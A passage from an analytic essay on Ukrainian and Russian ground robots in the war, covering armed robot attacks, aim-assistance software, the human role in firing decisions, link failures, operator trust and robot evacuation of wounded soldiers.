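Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported in November that Russian drones had stopped the largest of these attacks. The attack risked no infantry, but it must have used a lot of skilled labour. Bidochko says each additional drone generally needs another operator, so 28 robots might need 28 operators, besides the crews of any aircraft.

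In an earlier attack, soldiers of the 3rd Assault Brigade sent explosive-laden robots at a Russian dugout. According to the brigade, quoted in Defense One (2026), a second robot was already approaching when the Russians inside announced their surrender. Drones then led them to Ukrainian lines. The episode matters for oversight because somebody had to recognise the surrender on a screen and stop the robot in time. A robot that had lost its link, or that was following a plan to the end, might have killed them.

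### What aim assistance does

A remote gun is difficult to aim by hand because everything the operator sees is slightly out of date. Suppose a soldier 400 metres away runs across the view at 4 metres per second, and the video and the commands each take a quarter of a second to travel. The soldier will have moved 2 metres by the time the turret responds. The bullet then takes about 0.6 seconds to arrive, while the soldier covers another 2.4 metres and the bullet drops about 1.8 metres (½ × 9.8 × 0.6²).

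Software on the robot can take over most of this. A typical arrangement has five steps:

1. The software searches the video for shapes that resemble people or vehicles and draws a box round each one.
2. The operator examines the boxes and selects a target.
3. The software follows that target from frame to frame and turns the gun to match.
4. It adjusts the aim for distance, movement and the drop of the bullet.
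5. The operator gives the order to fire.

Because the robot does the tracking on board, delay in the link no longer spoils the aim. The gun will be pointing at the right person when the order to fire arrives, but that person may have dropped a rifle or raised both hands in the half-second since the robot sent the image to the operator.

In American terms, such a gun would be semi-autonomous. It would become an autonomous weapon if the software also took over steps 2 and 5, which may only require changing the settings. Neither Bidochko nor Noone says which steps the Kinburn robot performed by itself or who ordered it to fire.

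Ukrainian military officials maintain that people still make the decisions about lethal force, while developers warn that autonomous weapons are coming closer (Radio Slobodna Evropa, *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom*, October 2026). In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, said that nobody was using "killer robots" in Ukraine yet (Nover, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*).

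The officials' statement that a person decides is easy to believe for ground robots, because their operators are usually watching anyway. Aerial drones have much more need to complete the last seconds of an attack without a link. But the statement does not specify how long the person looks or what they can see. The wider policy is to automate as much as possible. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), Danylo Tsvyok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, calls AI an answer to Russia's greater numbers but rejects "AI for AI's sake".

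A soldier who cannot see a target without the software's help also cannot check whether the software has identified it correctly. Speaking about battlefield AI in general, one soldier told the Radio Svoboda journalist Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, that it was "super" because it can find a target a kilometre away and mark it with a square when you might not see it yourself. This helps against an enemy who hides, but the square may be around a Russian, a Ukrainian from the next position or somebody trying to surrender.

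A drone overhead gave the crew of the Droid TW a safeguard against this by showing them each target from a second angle. Two observers watching separate cameras are unlikely to make the same mistake. But if software trained on the same examples marks the targets in both pictures, the same error will appear in both more often.

### Russian robots

Russia has a serious programme but uses its ground robots much less than Ukraine does. Bidochko counts at least 32 documented models, at least 20 of them with confirmed combat use. The Depesha and Kurier are among the best known. Russian forces have also filled old tanks with explosives and driven them by remote control, similar to Germany's use of the Goliath.

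Communications explain much of the difference. In February 2026 Starlink blocked the Russian military from using its terminals, which left Russian crews without the link that Ukrainian crews rely on. Lost links had already badly hampered the remote-controlled Uran-9 in Syria. Russia is building its own satellite network, Rassvet, and Noone reports that it is also working with China on cheaper ways to block Starlink. If that effort succeeds, Ukrainian operators will face the same problem, and on-board driving will matter much more to both sides.

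Far less is known about what Russian operators think of their machines. Most available accounts come from Ukrainian and Western writers, who can count models in photographs and videos but cannot easily interview the crews.

### What operators trust

The Ukrainian operators who have talked to journalists like robots but aren't sentimental about individual ones. A Khartiia operator with the call sign Hornet said a robot is "just a piece of metal", worth nothing compared with a human life. He calculated that losing a two-person crew and its vehicle would cost the state about 50 times as much as losing a robot. Euromaidan Press' *Glovo on maxxed-out settings* takes its title from a pilot in another unit, who was comparing the work to the food delivery app Glovo.

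Ukrainian soldiers joke with their robots, as Carpenter's technicians did. Eugene's company has a recovery robot called Mr. Hook. When a supply robot sat on its trailer for a minute after the order to start, the Khartiia sergeant standing beside it, call sign Demon, called it "quad-bro" and offered to sweet-talk it into moving, and then it suddenly rolled off. The joke was partly meant for the operator, who was dozens of kilometres away. Demon could not tell whether a slow link or a fault had caused the delay, or whether the robot had moved on command, and he would probably have joked less if there had been a machine gun on the trailer.

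These soldiers mostly trust their own preparation. Robots arrive from the factory unfit for the front, and Khartiia's technicians add communication modules, program them and take them on test runs. Eugene's unit spends about a week on each robot and writes its own software, because government-issued software is slow to obtain and can't be modified. People who have installed a radio themselves know a good deal about how it fails. They base their trust on how the machine works, which Lee and See call process, as well as on its performance. They may find it harder to trust driving software in this way, because most units could not take it apart and repair it in a workshop.

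Operators distrust the link most. Eugene said the casualty survived the Starlink trip by luck. Pilots often keep a robot still until Russian drones leave the area, so waiting for hours is normal. Operators complain about connections, terrain and drones rather than automatic functions, which their robots rarely have.

### Putting a wounded soldier on board

Hornet's reasoning works when a robot is carrying water and ammunition, but not when it is carrying a casualty, because whatever destroys the robot may also kill the person on it.

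Crews accept that risk because the alternatives are so bad. Eugene said that soldiers waited a week on average for evacuation and that some had waited a month. Some died waiting. One man was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back after a 64-kilometre mission. Bidochko, citing a NATO white paper, describes a robot that took 12 hours to cover about 12 kilometres each way near Pokrovsk in March 2026. A drone hit the robot and its link failed for a while, but the soldier it had gone to collect survived.

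People tell these stories because they ended well. A fair estimate would compare the number of casualties who died on a robot with the number who died waiting or in a crewed vehicle. The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now carry out all its evacuations, which suggests that its commanders have made that comparison in some form. It could equally mean that the roads are now so dangerous that they have no choice.

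Commanders sometimes turn down robot missions. On the night CEPA's reporter visited, Eugene's company discussed sending a robot for a casualty, decided against it and delivered supplies instead. The next night it sent one and brought back two wounded soldiers. This looks more like calibrated trust than blind reliance, though the reporter does not explain why the company decided differently.

Colonel Maksym Golubok, who commands one of Khartiia's brigades, acknowledged that the robots had shortcomings but said they should eventually replace people completely in supply and evacuation (Militarnyi's *Khartiia ground drone evacuates wounded soldier 12 km from the front line*). The developers of the laser-mapped system plan to use it for evacuation next. If the software can still manage only a fraction of typical routes, it seems early to use it for moving wounded soldiers. Bridging short gaps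 in the signal would be a more modest first step, and it would have removed most of the delay on Eugene's 1.7-kilometre journey.

### Compared with peacetime expectations

Some peacetime forecasts of robot numbers were far too low. Ryan, a retired Australian general, predicted in 2018 that ground forces would use tens of thousands of robots by mid-century. Ukraine planned to order 25,000 in six months of 2026. According to UNITED24 Media, the defence minister wanted robots to eventually carry all front-line supplies.

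The number of ground robots in Ukraine has grown faster than their autonomy has advanced. Mass use came before self-driving, with operators driving the robots by remote control similar to the Wheelbarrow's. An American planner in 2012 might have expected the opposite order.

Attitudes to automatic driving also seem to differ. Massey's American soldiers wanted "full, hands-on control" of their carriers, while Ukrainian units are asking TENCORE for robots that can finish a trip alone. This difference may come entirely from the choices each group has, rather than from greater Ukrainian trust in the software. The Americans on exercise could easily steer by hand, and if automatic driving failed, somebody had to dig the carrier out. A Ukrainian operator whose link has failed cannot steer at all, so even mediocre software is better than a robot sitting on the road.

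Officers also tolerate more failure now, for the same reason. In Iraq, SWORDS was kept behind sandbags partly because of a few uncommanded movements. Ukrainian commanders lose robots every day and send more, and the 45-day defence suggests that they will leave an armed robot to hold a position. They are defending their own country with too few infantry, and soldiers with rifles are no longer the safe alternative to a robot that they were for an American officer in 2007.

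No systematic study of trust among Ukrainian operators seems to exist, so this account relies on a handful of interviews. Journalists usually meet crews chosen by a unit's press officers, and units that depend on donations have a reason to look competent. Soldiers who gave up on robots, or who waited for one that never came, are less likely to be interviewed. Mission totals measure reliance rather than trust, because a unit with no safe road will rely on a robot even if it thinks the robot is bad.

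The army already logs each mission, so it should be able to collect better evidence of operators' trust. For robots with automatic driving, it could record every change of control and the reason for it. Taking over is necessary when the software has stopped in front of a thicket, but an operator who takes over on a clear road, before anything has gone wrong, does not trust the software there, and the location might show developers why.
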